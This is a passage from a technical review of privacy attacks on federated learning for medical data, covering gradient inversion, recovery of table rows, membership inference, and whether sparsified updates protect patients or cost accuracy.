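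$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,m_{\text{batch}}.$$

Suppose a site takes one training step and a running mean goes from 0.50 to 0.53. If the site sends its running statistics to the server along with the weights, the server can solve for the batch mean, which is 0.80. If the batch is a single scan, that number describes one patient. After many batches, the running mean blends all of them, and the server can no longer separate them. Withholding these statistics also makes it much harder for an attacker to reproduce the site's training.

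A server that follows the protocol can use only what the normal model reveals. A malicious server can send out weights designed to make each record leave a separate trace in the update. Du and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because sites could notice the tampering, but that assumes someone at the hospital inspects the weights before training.

The stage of training also matters, but the findings conflict. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks over 100 rounds and succeeded only in the early rounds. Fan and colleagues found that a randomly initialised network leaked more in its first round than a pretrained one, but the difference was negligible after several rounds. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022), Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues recovered sharper images late in training, and less recognisable ones when the network had started from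 random weights. The three groups used different attacks and networks, so a hospital can't assume that any stage is safe.

### Tests on medical images

Hatamizadeh and colleagues studied image networks with batch normalisation, a common set-up in medicine. Geiping and colleagues' attack, and a later study that applied it to medical images, relied on the running statistics in batch normalisation staying fixed. Normal training changes these statistics, and the earlier attack then failed even for a site with one scan. Hatamizadeh and colleagues built an attack that accounts for the changes and tested it on simulated sites with chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

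Eight of the sites had between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of four or eight. The researchers included a ninth site with a single image as a worst case. The attack started from an average chest X-ray made from public data. This average already had a structural similarity of 0.37 to the target X-ray, where 1 means identical. The researchers therefore counted a reconstruction as a leak only if it was closer to a real training image than the average was.

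Only the site with one image clearly leaked its data; even a site that took a single training step on eight images did not. In later rounds, the reconstructions for the larger sites began to look like real chest X-rays. They matched no patient in the training data, but an attacker could easily mistake them for patients' scans.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably exaggerated the risk. All of them worked for NVIDIA, which makes the federated-learning software they used, but their results on batch size and local steps agree with those of other groups. They tested one type of network on classification tasks and did not try attacks that use image generators.

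Das, Amini and Wu (2024) reach a more worrying conclusion in *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data*. They ran four attacks, including Geiping and colleagues', on images of skin cancer, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. They report that attackers could reconstruct private images accurately and that adding random noise didn't always prevent this. The results show that medical images have no special resistance to these attacks. However, each site in their set-up sends a single gradient per round, so a hospital that takes hundreds of steps per round can learn little about its own risk from this study.

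### The dispute over realistic conditions

In papers presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Du and colleagues call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible", while Fan and colleagues set out to show that it works in realistic conditions.

Fan and colleagues assumed an honest server that knows the learning rate and batch size but has no batch statistics and no similar data. They chose the other conditions after reviewing medical studies and the default settings of federated-learning software. Their attack, FedLeak, tries to match only the largest half of the gradient's entries. This worked better than matching all of them, which matters for any plan to send only the largest entries. The attack took about 20 minutes on one graphics card.

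The simulation had 100 sites, and one of its datasets consists of microscope images of lung and colon tissue, with 200 images per site. The table shows how the reconstructions got worse as each site took more training steps on batches of 16 images. PSNR is a standard measure of image quality, and the last column converts it into a typical error per pixel, as a share of the full brightness range.

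| Local steps | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.40 | 12% |
| 2 | 16.74 | 15% |
| 4 | 15.57 | 17% |
| 8 | 14.34 | 19% |
| 12 | 13.55 | 21% |

Twelve steps are about one pass through a site's data. Three volunteers checked reconstructions from one site against the originals and judged that 20.4% showed much the same thing, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack. Images of skin lesions were easier to reconstruct because they have less fine detail. After one step on a batch of 16 images, the reconstructions had a PSNR of 23.35, a pixel error of about 7%.

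The volunteers had the originals next to the reconstructions, which an attacker would not, so a success rate of one in five does not mean that a server could identify one patient in five. Two tissue images can also look alike because they show the same kind of tissue. Still, the attack reconstructed some images well enough for people to recognise their content, with an honest server and after a full pass through the data. Earlier attacks had almost never achieved this.

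The two papers reach different conclusions, but both found that each extra step makes reconstruction harder. Du and colleagues tested older attacks and stopped at ten steps, while Fan and colleagues used a stronger attack and stopped at twelve. Many hospitals take far more. In the earlier example, the smallest of the three hospitals took 100 steps per round and the largest took 600. In the table, each doubling of the steps lowers PSNR by a little over one point. If that continued, PSNR would fall to 10 at around 80 to 100 steps, and Fan and colleagues consider an image meaningless below that value. No one in this dispute has tested that range on medical images, so the estimate is rough, and a better attack could move the limit.

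By contrast, a small hospital with 200 scans and one pass per round would be within the range where FedLeak recovered some images. It could take more local steps as a defense, but in Fan and colleagues' test, going from one step to twelve lowered the model's accuracy from about 90% to 85%. Secure aggregation was more effective, stopping the attack once the server could see only the sum of three sites' updates.

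### Exact recovery of rows in a table

Two papers from 2026 use the division described above to recover table rows exactly, and provide a way to check that a recovered row is real. A recovered row is either right or wrong, unlike a scan, which may be too blurred to be useful to an attacker. Neither paper tested its method on hospital records, but the methods would apply to clinical models that begin with a fully connected layer, as networks for laboratory values and medical histories often do.

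Diana and colleagues assume a malicious server that changes the first layer so that its neurons activate at different thresholds. The difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients then comes only from the records that lie between their thresholds. If there is only one such record, the server can recover it by dividing the difference in weight gradients by the difference in bias gradients. In later rounds the server divides the groups further, and it uses an algebraic test to tell when it has isolated a single record.

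The attack recovered all 2,048 rows of a set of American census records in 11 rounds, without a single false row. The site had trained on all its rows in one step. Diana and colleagues also tried the multi-step training that hospitals normally use, with 1,024 rows and 30 rounds of attack:

| Local steps per round | Rows recovered exactly | False rows among those returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one pass, batches of 512) | 78% | 18% |
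| 8 (one pass, batches of 128) | 55% | 3% |
| 10 (five passes, batches of 512) | 53% | 20% |
| 40 (five passes, batches of 128) | 25% | 9% |

Multi-step training therefore weakens this attack without stopping it. With forty steps, the attack still recovered a quarter of the rows exactly, although the check no longer guaranteed that each row was real. The test used a very low learning rate, 0.0001, so the site's model changed little from step to step. A higher learning rate would probably protect the rows better, but a malicious server may control that setting.

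The main obstacle to the attack is that someone has to tamper with the model. The altered first layer gives every neuron the same weights, which a hospital could spot with a simple check. The model would also presumably make poor predictions during the attack. But Diana and colleagues assume that sites train whatever model they receive. In the deployments that Kuo, Yadav and Smith heard about, hospitals trusted one coordinator under a contract, so an intruder who took over the coordinator's server might face no technical check.

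*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes an attack that requires no tampering. Suppose one neuron is active only for patient A, another for A and B, and a third for A, B and C. The server recovers A's record from the first neuron by division. It can then calculate what A contributed to the other two neurons and subtract it, which leaves only B's contribution in the second. Subtracting B's contribution from the third leaves only C's. Before each subtraction, the server runs the recovered record through its own copy of the model and checks that it would have produced the observed gradient. This check also reveals the patient's label.

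The table shows how much of a batch an honest server recovered from a single gradient, using a layer of 1,000 neurons:

| Data | 64 records | 128 records | 256 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Movement data from phones | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Recovery falls steeply between batch sizes of 128 and 256 because the process stops once no neuron has exactly one unknown record left. A malicious server that used similar data to guide its changes to the biases recovered every row of the phone data in batches of 512.

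This attack's main assumption is that the update is the gradient from one training step, which doesn't hold for hospitals' usual multi-step training. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave multi-step training to future work, along with networks that begin with convolutional layers, as most networks that read scans do. They describe the network as "honestly trained" in their abstract, but they tested the honest-server case with random starting weights, so the results apply most directly to the first round.

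Both papers used 64-bit numbers, while most systems train with 32-bit ones. Even at 64 bits, rounding errors kept Diana and colleagues from recovering all of the phone data. A small model also limits what can be recovered. The Swedish network for predicting heart attacks had ten input variables and 66 weights, so its first layer had at most six neurons, far too few to separate thousands of patients in one round.

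A hospital that sends one gradient per round from a batch of 64 patients could expose all of them, even to an honest server. The attack would recover unusual patients first. In one batch of 256 images that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi followed step by step, it recovered 61, mostly images that activated rarely used neurons. In hospital data, those would presumably be patients with extreme test results or rare conditions, who are also the easiest to recognise from their records.

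### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference aims to determine only whether a given person's record was in the training data. An attacker can learn this from an update or a model even when the record itself cannot be reconstructed.

Models often fit their training cases better than new ones, so someone who has the finished model can test whether a person's record was used to train it. They run the record through the model and compare the error with the errors for similar people who weren't in the training data. An unusually small error suggests that the record was used. A server can also calculate the gradient that the record would produce and check whether the hospital's update points partly in the same direction. One patient among 10,000 changes the update very little, but the server gets a new update to check in every round.

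How much an attacker learns from finding out that someone was in the training data depends on whom the study included. Most people in the Swedish heart study stayed healthy, so knowing that someone took part reveals almost nothing about their health. Every patient in the Cancer AI Alliance's project on early radiation has cancer that has reached the bones, so knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis, as it would in a study of people with HIV. Das and colleagues list stigma, job loss and refusal of insurance among the possible consequences of exposed health information.

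Even an unreliable test can do harm. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an employee was in an HIV study, and uses a test that flags 10% of the people who were in it and 1% of those who weren't. If the test flags the employee, the probability rises to about 9%. That is far from proof, but it may be enough for the employer to fire them. This test would look poor if judged only by its average accuracy, because it misses nine out of ten participants.

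The attacker must already have the person's data. Someone who holds a patient's cancer scan probably already knows the diagnosis, so the danger is greater for models that use routine information. An insurer or employer, for example, might have a person's age, weight and blood results without knowing that the person is on a disease register.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared each reconstructed X-ray with almost 3,000 training and validation images from all the sites, and checked whether the closest one came from the site under attack. For the site with one image, it always did until they added a lot of noise. For the other sites, the share of images they could identify this way fell below 10% with much less noise. But this test starts from a reconstruction, so it would miss anyone whose presence in the training data shows only in the model's errors or in the direction of an update.

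Large batches and many local steps are therefore less reliable protection against membership inference than against reconstruction. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation alone doesn't stop such attacks either, so systems typically combine it with differential privacy.

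## Whether a sparse update reveals less

Early experiments gave some support to the idea that sparsification protects patients as a side effect. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) introduced the search for a matching image in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* and looked for ways to stop it. They set the smallest entries of a gradient to zero and ran their attack on the rest.

Dropping up to 10% of the gradient entries had almost no effect on the attack. At 20%, the reconstructed images had obvious artefacts, and beyond that they were unrecognisable. Other researchers had already trained networks while dropping more than 99% of the entries without losing accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that compressing gradients was a practical defence.

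However, the tested attack was weak. It worked only on batches of up to eight images, each at most 64 by 64 pixels, and it needed a modified network. More importantly for judging the defence, it did not account for the entries missing from the sparse update.

In the eight-entry update used earlier to illustrate top-k, a site using $k = 2$ sends 0.30 at position 1 and −0.40 at position 4. If an attacker guesses the patient's scan exactly but compares all eight entries of its gradient with the update, treating the six missing entries as zeros, the correct scan gets an error of 0.20. This is large relative to the update's length of 0.54, and the search may move away from the right answer. An attacker who knows that the site uses top-k would compare only positions 1 and 4, where the correct scan's gradient matches exactly. That attacker would also know that no missing entry can be larger than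 0.30 in absolute value. The failure of an attack that ignores this information is therefore weak evidence that a better attack would fail.

### A stronger attack at lower densities

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues tested sparsification against Geiping and colleagues' stronger attack. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and tried to reconstruct 50 of them. They gave the attacker the labels and the exact batch statistics, which a server would not normally have. The table shows LPIPS scores (lower means a closer likeness). "Closest" is the attacker's best reconstruction.

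| Density | Model accuracy | One image, average | One image, closest | Batch of 16, average | Batch of 16, closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 93.2% | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 30% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 89.9% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
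| 0.1% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

Dropping half the entries gave no protection, and the images were still recognisable when only 10% of entries were kept. Huang and colleagues estimate that stopping this attack by sparsification alone may require keeping only 0.1% of entries, which lowered accuracy by about ten points. They took Zhu and colleagues' threshold for safety to be dropping 70% of entries, but the original paper puts it at about 20%. Neither level protected against the stronger attack.

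Sparsification and larger batches both made the reconstructed images worse. Increasing the batch size from one image to 16 raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.45, slightly more than dropping 95% of the entries did for a single image. A larger batch also doesn't require a site to discard any of its update.

A combination of defences did better than extreme sparsification. The researchers blended each training image with three others, randomly flipped pixel signs, and sent 10% of the update's entries. With batches of 32, the average score was 0.73 and accuracy was 86.1%. Sending 0.1% of the entries without blending gave a score of 0.63 and lower accuracy.

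### Why the largest entries reveal so much

*Revisiting Gradient Pruning* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why top-k protects so little. The first is that top-k keeps the sparse update close to the full one. In the eight-entry example, the two entries sent hold 86% of the squared length, so the sparse update points in nearly the same direction as the full one (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.93). Geiping and colleagues' attack compares only directions. Top-k preserves accuracy for the same reason, since the entries that matter most for training are also the ones that best match the data.

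The second reason is that large entries can give away the label. In the last layer of a network that chooses between diagnoses, each diagnosis $i$ has a bias $b_i$, and for one patient its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y],$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to diagnosis $i$, and the last term is 1 for the true diagnosis $y$ and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.2, tuberculosis 0.3 and no disease 0.5, and the patient has pneumonia. The three gradients are −0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. They always add up to zero, so the entry for the true diagnosis is as large as all the others combined. If the site sends only one of the three, it sends the one that reveals the diagnosis.

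If the model had given pneumonia a probability of 0.99, the entry would have been only −0.01, and top-k would probably have left it out. Top-k therefore tends to hide diagnoses the model already gets right and reveal those it gets wrong, which are likely to include rare and unusual cases.

Sparsification also leaves the values it sends exact. The 72-year-old in the earlier example produced gradients of −0.36 for age, −0.70 for creatinine, −0.50 for diabetes and −0.50 for the bias. If the site uses top-k to send only the three largest in magnitude, an attacker can still divide the creatinine and diabetes gradients by the bias gradient to recover a creatinine level of 1.4 and a diabetes value of 1. The age gradient isn't sent, so the attacker can work out only that the patient is no older than 100.

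Sparsification also does not necessarily hide the diagnosis codes that non-zero positions can reveal. Suppose a model takes 1,000 codes as input and its first layer has 100 neurons, so the layer has 100,000 weights. A patient with eight codes can produce non-zero gradients for at most 800 of those weights. At 1% density, the site would send 1,000 entries from this layer, which would include every non-zero gradient. After a full round of training on many patients, a non-zero position shows only that someone at the hospital had the code, but for a very rare disease that may be enough to identify a patient.

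The pattern of zeros also helps an attacker imitate the defence. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *CENSOR* that anyone who sees a sparse update can estimate its density by counting the non-zero entries. The attacker can then sparsify the gradient of each candidate image in the same way before comparing it with the real update.

Top-k stops some attacks that depend on particular entries. Xue and colleagues tested one that works backwards through the network layer by layer. At 20% density, the structural similarity (SSIM) between reconstructions and originals fell from 0.97 to 0.25. When a malicious server inserted its own layer into the model, SSIM fell from 0.93 to 0.04. Both attacks calculate images from exact relationships between entries, which no longer hold when entries are missing. The attacks on table rows in the previous section also divide and subtract particular entries,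 so a sparse update could make some rows impossible to recover. An attack that searches for a matching image doesn't need particular entries and can use whichever ones arrive.

### Photographs recovered at 5% density

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, reconstructed photographs from sparse updates produced by several steps of local training. Their attack first searches for a version of each image at a quarter of the original width and height. At each step of the search, it enlarges this version, calculates the resulting gradient and compares it with the update. A neural network trained on public photographs then sharpens the result.

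Searching for a small image reduces the number of unknown values for a 128 by 128 pixel colour photograph from 49,152 to 3,072. With full updates, combining this search with sharpening improved the LPIPS score from about 0.7 to 0.2, and neither worked well alone.

An attacker could recover a blurred scan from an update at 1% density, even though the update has too few numbers to determine every pixel of the original. Reducing a 224-by-224 scan to a quarter of its width and height leaves only 3,136 unknown values, and the update's 12,000 numbers supply almost four for each. The attacker could then use public scans to fill in the detail, although some of that detail would be invented. The limited number of values in the update still offers some protection for larger batches, since 16 small scans have as many unknown values as one full-size scan.

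In Yue and colleagues' experiments, each site trained for five passes on a batch of 16 photographs. The server was honest and knew the labels, and the network had no batch normalisation. They reconstructed images that looked similar to the originals from top-k updates at 5% density and from updates quantised to three bits per number. For updates that contained only the sign of each entry, they adapted the search to compare signs. The average SSIM was then only 0.37, partly because the contrast was wrong, but the main objects and the structure of the background were still visible, so a low score doesn't prove that an image is safe.

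Geiping and colleagues' attack failed in this setting even when the site sent its full update. Anyone who tested top-k with that attack here would have seen only unrecognisable images and might have wrongly credited sparsification for the failure.

Yue and colleagues conclude that nobody should treat privacy as a by-product of compression. They also conjecture, without proof, that some attack will always work unless an update shares almost no information with the data. Their test favoured the attacker in two ways. The test photographs came from the same collection used to train the sharpening network, which is realistic for chest X-rays because attackers can download public ones. The training was also only five passes over 16 images, whereas a hospital may take hundreds of steps, so this advantage applies only to sites with very few cases.

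### Dropping the largest entries as well

Xue and colleagues argue that the problem is top-k and that choosing different entries can protect privacy. In their method, dual gradient pruning, each site sorts the entries in every layer by size, drops the largest 5% and the smallest 75%, and sends the remaining 20%.

In the eight-entry example, a similar rule would drop −0.40 and the five smallest entries and send 0.30 and −0.15. The site still sends two numbers but leaves out 61% of the squared length instead of 14%, so an attacker has a much less accurate picture of the full update.

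The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated sites, and attacked updates computed from single images. Both top-k and dual pruning used 20% density and error feedback. The table gives SSIM for two attacks that search for a matching image, where lower means better protection:

| Defence | Geiping and colleagues' attack | Yin and colleagues' attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.954 | 0.918 | 93.6% |
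| Top-k | 0.769 | 0.697 | 93.4% |
| Dual pruning | 0.287 | 0.199 | 93.4% |
| Random noise | 0.333 | 0.305 | 76.0% |

Dual pruning protected single images, the easiest target for an attacker, far better than top-k did, without reducing accuracy. But it depends on error feedback, without which models did poorly and some failed to converge. The site stores the largest entries and adds them back in the next round, where they may be even larger, so it could withhold some of them for a long time.

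Dual pruning's advantage over top-k shrinks when top-k sends fewer entries. Xue and colleagues found that top-k at about 5% density gave roughly the same protection as dual pruning at 20%. At those densities, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.7% with top-k and 74.0% with dual pruning. The gap was wider for the smallest network, at 26.8% against 32.4%. A site with a large network could therefore get most of the same benefit from ordinary top-k while sending a quarter as many entries.

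The paper also presents a theorem as a privacy guarantee, but the theorem only raises an upper limit on the attacker's error. A guarantee would need a lower limit, because a higher upper limit allows a larger error without forcing one. Another inequality in the paper gives a lower limit, which Xue and colleagues call non-rigorous, but they apply it to an attacker whose image reproduces the sparse update exactly, including the zeros. An attacker who compares only the entries that arrived can avoid that limit. The search attacks in the table make no special allowance for dual pruning, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knows the rule.

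### Tests on medical images

Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025) compared sparsification with other defences on chest X-rays and retinal photographs in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*. They divided the data among nine simulated sites in the same way as Hatamizadeh and colleagues, with a single image at one site. The network had batch normalisation, and the attackers could use its statistics.

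The paper's own defence changes the training images instead of the update. Each site runs a "shadow" model, an image generator that imitates an attacker by trying to reconstruct the site's scans. The site adds more noise to a scan where the shadow model succeeds, reduces the noise in areas that the diagnostic model relies on, and then trains on the altered scans.

The table gives F1, a measure of diagnostic accuracy where 1 is perfect, and SSIM for two attacks. One attack uses an image generator, and the other adjusts the pixels directly, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues' attack did. The SSIM scores are averages over all nine sites and five rounds.

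| Defence | X-rays: F1 | X-rays: generator | X-rays: direct | Retina: F1 | Retina: generator | Retina: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.978 | 0.486 | 0.531 | 0.870 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| Sparsification | 0.968 | 0.437 | 0.539 | 0.861 | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Noise on updates | 0.860 | 0.464 | 0.531 | 0.798 | 0.409 | 0.359 |
| Shadow defence | 0.967 | 0.286 | 0.384 | 0.861 | 0.245 | 0.277 |

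Sparsification barely changed three of the four SSIM scores and lowered the fourth by 0.05. The comparison has only one sparsification setting, so it can't show whether sending fewer entries would have helped more. The shadow defence lowered every score substantially and reduced F1 by about one point, roughly as much as sparsification did.

It is hard to infer the risk to patients from these differences because the generator attack was weak. Even at the site with one image, nearly all the reconstructions resembled an average scan more than the patient's, whichever defence the site used. The test therefore gives no good evidence that sparsification protects patients, nor does it show that sparse updates expose them.

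The shadow defence also has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues note that an attacker may struggle to reverse the noise without knowing how the site calculated it. But hospitals in a federation normally run the same software, so the server's operator probably knows the calculation. The method also has no privacy budget, and a stronger attacker could train a network to remove the noise, much as Yue and colleagues trained one to sharpen blurred images.

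None of these experiments combines clinical data, sparse updates from many local steps, and an attacker who allows for the missing entries. Jiang and colleagues come closest, with at least 64 steps per round at their largest site, but they used general attacks that did not allow for the missing entries. Yue and colleagues attacked sparse updates after several passes of training, but they used photographs rather than clinical data. Fan and colleagues' attack on tissue images already concentrates on the largest entries, so top-k might not hinder it much, but they tested it on full updates. A hospital that wants to rely on sparsification would need to test this combination on its own model.

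### Brain scans and sparse models

Supporters of sparsification also cite a study in which a very sparse model revealed less about whose data it was trained on. In *Towards Sparsified Federated Neuroimaging Models via Weight Pruning*, Stripelis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate people's age from brain MRI scans. Doctors are interested in such estimates because a brain that looks older than the person's actual age can be a sign of disease. The study used scans from about 10,400 healthy participants in UK Biobank, a large British research collection, with 7,312 of them used for training.

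The researchers divided the training scans among eight simulated sites and trained the model for 40 rounds, using the progressive pruning described earlier. Each site then attacked each of the other seven, for 56 attacks in total. The attacking site used its own training scans and some unseen scans to learn how the model responds to each kind. It then tried to tell another site's training scans from unseen ones, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

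These are the results for sites with unequal numbers of scans but similar age ranges:

| Final density | Weights left | Average error in age | Attack accuracy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,950,401 | 2.88 years | 66% | 50 of 56 |
| 15% | 442,561 | 2.88 years | 67.1% | 52 of 56 |
| 10% | 295,041 | 2.86 years | 67.2% | 51 of 56 |
| 5% | 147,521 | 2.86 years | 65.9% | 54 of 56 |
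| 1% | 29,505 | 3.02 years | 59.6% | 47 of 56 |

Pruning 95% of the weights neither worsened the age estimates nor improved privacy. Attacks became less accurate only when the server pruned 99%, and the average error in age then rose by 5%. No model in this table improves privacy without losing accuracy. Stripelis and colleagues describe pruning as a "triple win" for communication, running costs and privacy, but their finding that privacy improves beyond 95% pruning comes from training on pooled data.

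The improvement at 1% density is still worthwhile, since the attacker's advantage over guessing fell from 16 points to about 10. But the researchers report a smaller benefit, about 5%, when the sites had patients of different ages, as real hospitals often do.

Stripelis and colleagues suggest that a heavily pruned network has less capacity to memorise its training data. The full model has about 400 weights for every training scan, while the model at 1% density has four. Part of the effect may come from the model fitting its training scans less well.

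This evidence is about the final sparse model and gives little indication of what a server can learn from a site's updates. When the final density was 5%, the model still had 74% of its weights in round 5 and 48% in round 10, so sites sent fairly full updates early in training, when updates may reveal the most. Zhang and colleagues tried five reconstruction attacks on updates from single images and found that most succeeded only in the first few passes through the data, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues recovered sharper images later in training.

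A model trained with sparse updates can still use all of its weights. Error feedback is meant to bring it close to the model that full updates would have produced. If it does, the model has probably memorised about as much about the patients in its training data.

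## How sparse updates can be in diagnosis and prediction models

A hospital joins a federation to get a better model than it could train alone. If sparsification reduces accuracy by more than joining improves it, the hospital would do better on its own. The accuracy gained by joining therefore limits how much of each update the hospital can leave out.

### How much accuracy there is to lose

The gain from federated learning is sometimes tiny. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared federated and local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals. The models used 22 routine measurements, such as age, blood pressure and blood counts, to predict deaths among 17,022 patients who had taken a COVID-19 test. Each hospital tested both models on the same fifth of its patients.

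Federation raised AUC by an average of 0.0018 for logistic regression and 0.0599 for a small neural network. A 0.01 drop in AUC from sparsification would be more than five times the logistic regression's gain but about a sixth of the neural network's.

Gains varied widely between hospitals, and most of the improvement was at those with fewer than 500 patients. At the smallest, which had 86 patients, the federated neural network raised AUC by 0.35, but the test set had only about 17 patients and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.62. The local versions of both models were slightly better than the federated ones at the two largest hospitals. One hospital, in Luziânia, had an AUC 0.088 lower with the federated network than with its local one. The confidence interval for the gain included zero at most hospitals.

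A large hospital may therefore gain too little from federation to accept any loss in performance from sparse updates, while a small one could accept a noticeable loss and still benefit. Neither would need sparse updates for models like these, because the neural network has about 700 weights and a full update takes up less than 3 kB. Sparsification is meant for much larger models, usually ones that analyse scans, which can also gain more from federation.

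### A quarter of the updates at 20 institutes

The largest real federation to try sparse updates trained EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient with suspected COVID-19 will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at an emergency department. Dayan, Roth and Zhong (2021, *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*) trained it at 20 institutes on four continents, with 16,148 cases. Each case combined a chest X-ray with about 20 vital signs, laboratory results and other details. For the 24-hour prediction, the federated model had an average AUC of 0.920 on the sites' own test patients, compared with 0.795 for models that the sites trained alone. This gain of 0.125 is twice the gain for the Brazilian neural network.

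In a separate test, each site sent only the largest changes in its weights. Dayan and colleagues report "comparable performance" when sites sent 25% of the changes. Neither the text nor the caption of the accompanying graph gives this model's AUC or the spread between runs, so readers can't tell from the text whether "comparable" means a loss of 0.001 or 0.02. An earlier version of the study, *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021), makes the same claim, also without numbers.

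Sending only 25% of the changes may also be a smaller achievement than it seems. EXAM uses a ready-made image network, ResNet-34, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers, and a second network to combine these with the patient's other data. The model did best when the sites kept the image network fixed and trained only the second network. The sites also used only the non-zero changes to calculate the cut-off for sending. If the image network was fixed in the sparse test too, the sites sent a quarter of the changes to the second network alone. We would then learn little from the test about sparsifying updates to the image network, where most of the difficulty of reading scans lies.

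A density of 25% also saves little. In the earlier example of a model with 1.2 million weights, it would shrink the message by a factor of 2.4, counting the positions of the values sent, while sending every value in 8 bits would shrink it by a factor of four. Dayan and colleagues present partial sharing mainly as a privacy measure and call it a differential privacy technique, but the method as they describe it adds no noise and has no privacy budget, so it does not guarantee differential privacy.

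Flores and colleagues report that slow or interrupted connections sometimes kept a site's update out of a round in EXAM, which is rare evidence that connections matter in a working federation. Smaller messages might have helped the slow sites, but the researchers suggest letting sites send their updates late.

### A fixed mask for children's brain scans

Thapaliya, Ohib and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient federated learning for distributed neuroimaging data*, give the most informative figures on how accuracy changes with density. They trained a network to tell boys from girls using brain MRI scans from the ABCD study, which follows American children from the age of nine or ten. The task is a convenient test because the answer is known for every child, though it is not a diagnosis. The data cover 11,875 children from 21 sites, and the researchers simulated the federation. They don't report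 the number of weights, but the convolutional layers they list would contain about 2.5 million if the filters were 3 by 3 by 3, a common size.

NeuroSFL uses a fixed mask. Before training, each site scores every weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the model's error would change without that weight. The sites add up their scores, keep the weights with the highest totals and permanently set the rest to zero. They exchange one full-sized list of scores at the start, then send only the remaining weights.

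The table shows accuracy in per cent. The random mask is the same at every site, and the last row uses masks based on single sites' scores:

| Method | 100% density | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSFL | 92.5 | 92.4 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 71.2 |
| Shared random mask | 90.4 | 89.2 | 84.5 | 71.4 | 47.5 |
| Single-site masks | 91.6 | 80.2 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 52.7 |

NeuroSFL lost almost no accuracy at 50% density, 4 to 5 percentage points at 20% and 10%, and 21 points at 5%, where accuracy fell from 92.5% to 71.2%. Since guessing would be right about half the time, this last drop roughly halves the model's advantage over chance.

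Combining the scores from all sites greatly improved accuracy. At 20% density, single-site masks did no better than guessing, while even a random mask shared by all sites did far better. This fits the earlier finding by Stripelis and colleagues that a mask from one randomly chosen site reduces accuracy.

Thapaliya and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs, but the first column gives a hint of it. At 100% density no method removes anything, so all three should be equivalent to ordinary federated averaging. Yet their results range from 90.4% to 92.5%, and the paper's separate result for federated averaging is 90.5%. Differences of about two points can therefore arise without any change in density. The researchers say that NeuroSFL at 50% density surpassed the full models, but its lead over the better of them is only 0.3 points, well below that variation. The losses at 20% density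 and below are clearly larger than it.

The researchers also divided the children unevenly among 10, 20 and 30 simulated sites and measured F1. At 5% density, F1 was 79.2% with 20 sites and 76.4% with 30. With 10 sites, it was at least 84.8% at every density. It is surprising that these scores are higher than the 71.2% accuracy in the main experiment, since uneven data usually make training harder. The difference may be because F1 and accuracy are different measures, or because a site with mostly boys or mostly girls is easier to score well on. Results at 5% density may also vary a lot from run to run.

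Other pruning methods can remove more weights. The brain-age model described earlier lost no accuracy at a final density of 5%, but its server removed weights gradually during training, whereas NeuroSFL has to select them before training starts. The tasks also differ, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the timing of pruning.

Thapaliya and colleagues also timed their method on COINSTAC, a working platform for brain-imaging research, with five locations from Virginia to Frankfurt. For this test they used the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, not brain scans. At 10% density, the average time to collect the sites' weights in each round was as follows:

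| Network | Full weights | NeuroSFL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 0.285 s | 0.238 s | 1.20 |
| ResNet-44 | 0.409 s | 0.328 s | 1.24 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.531 s | 0.407 s | 1.30 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.812 s | 0.781 s | 2.32 |

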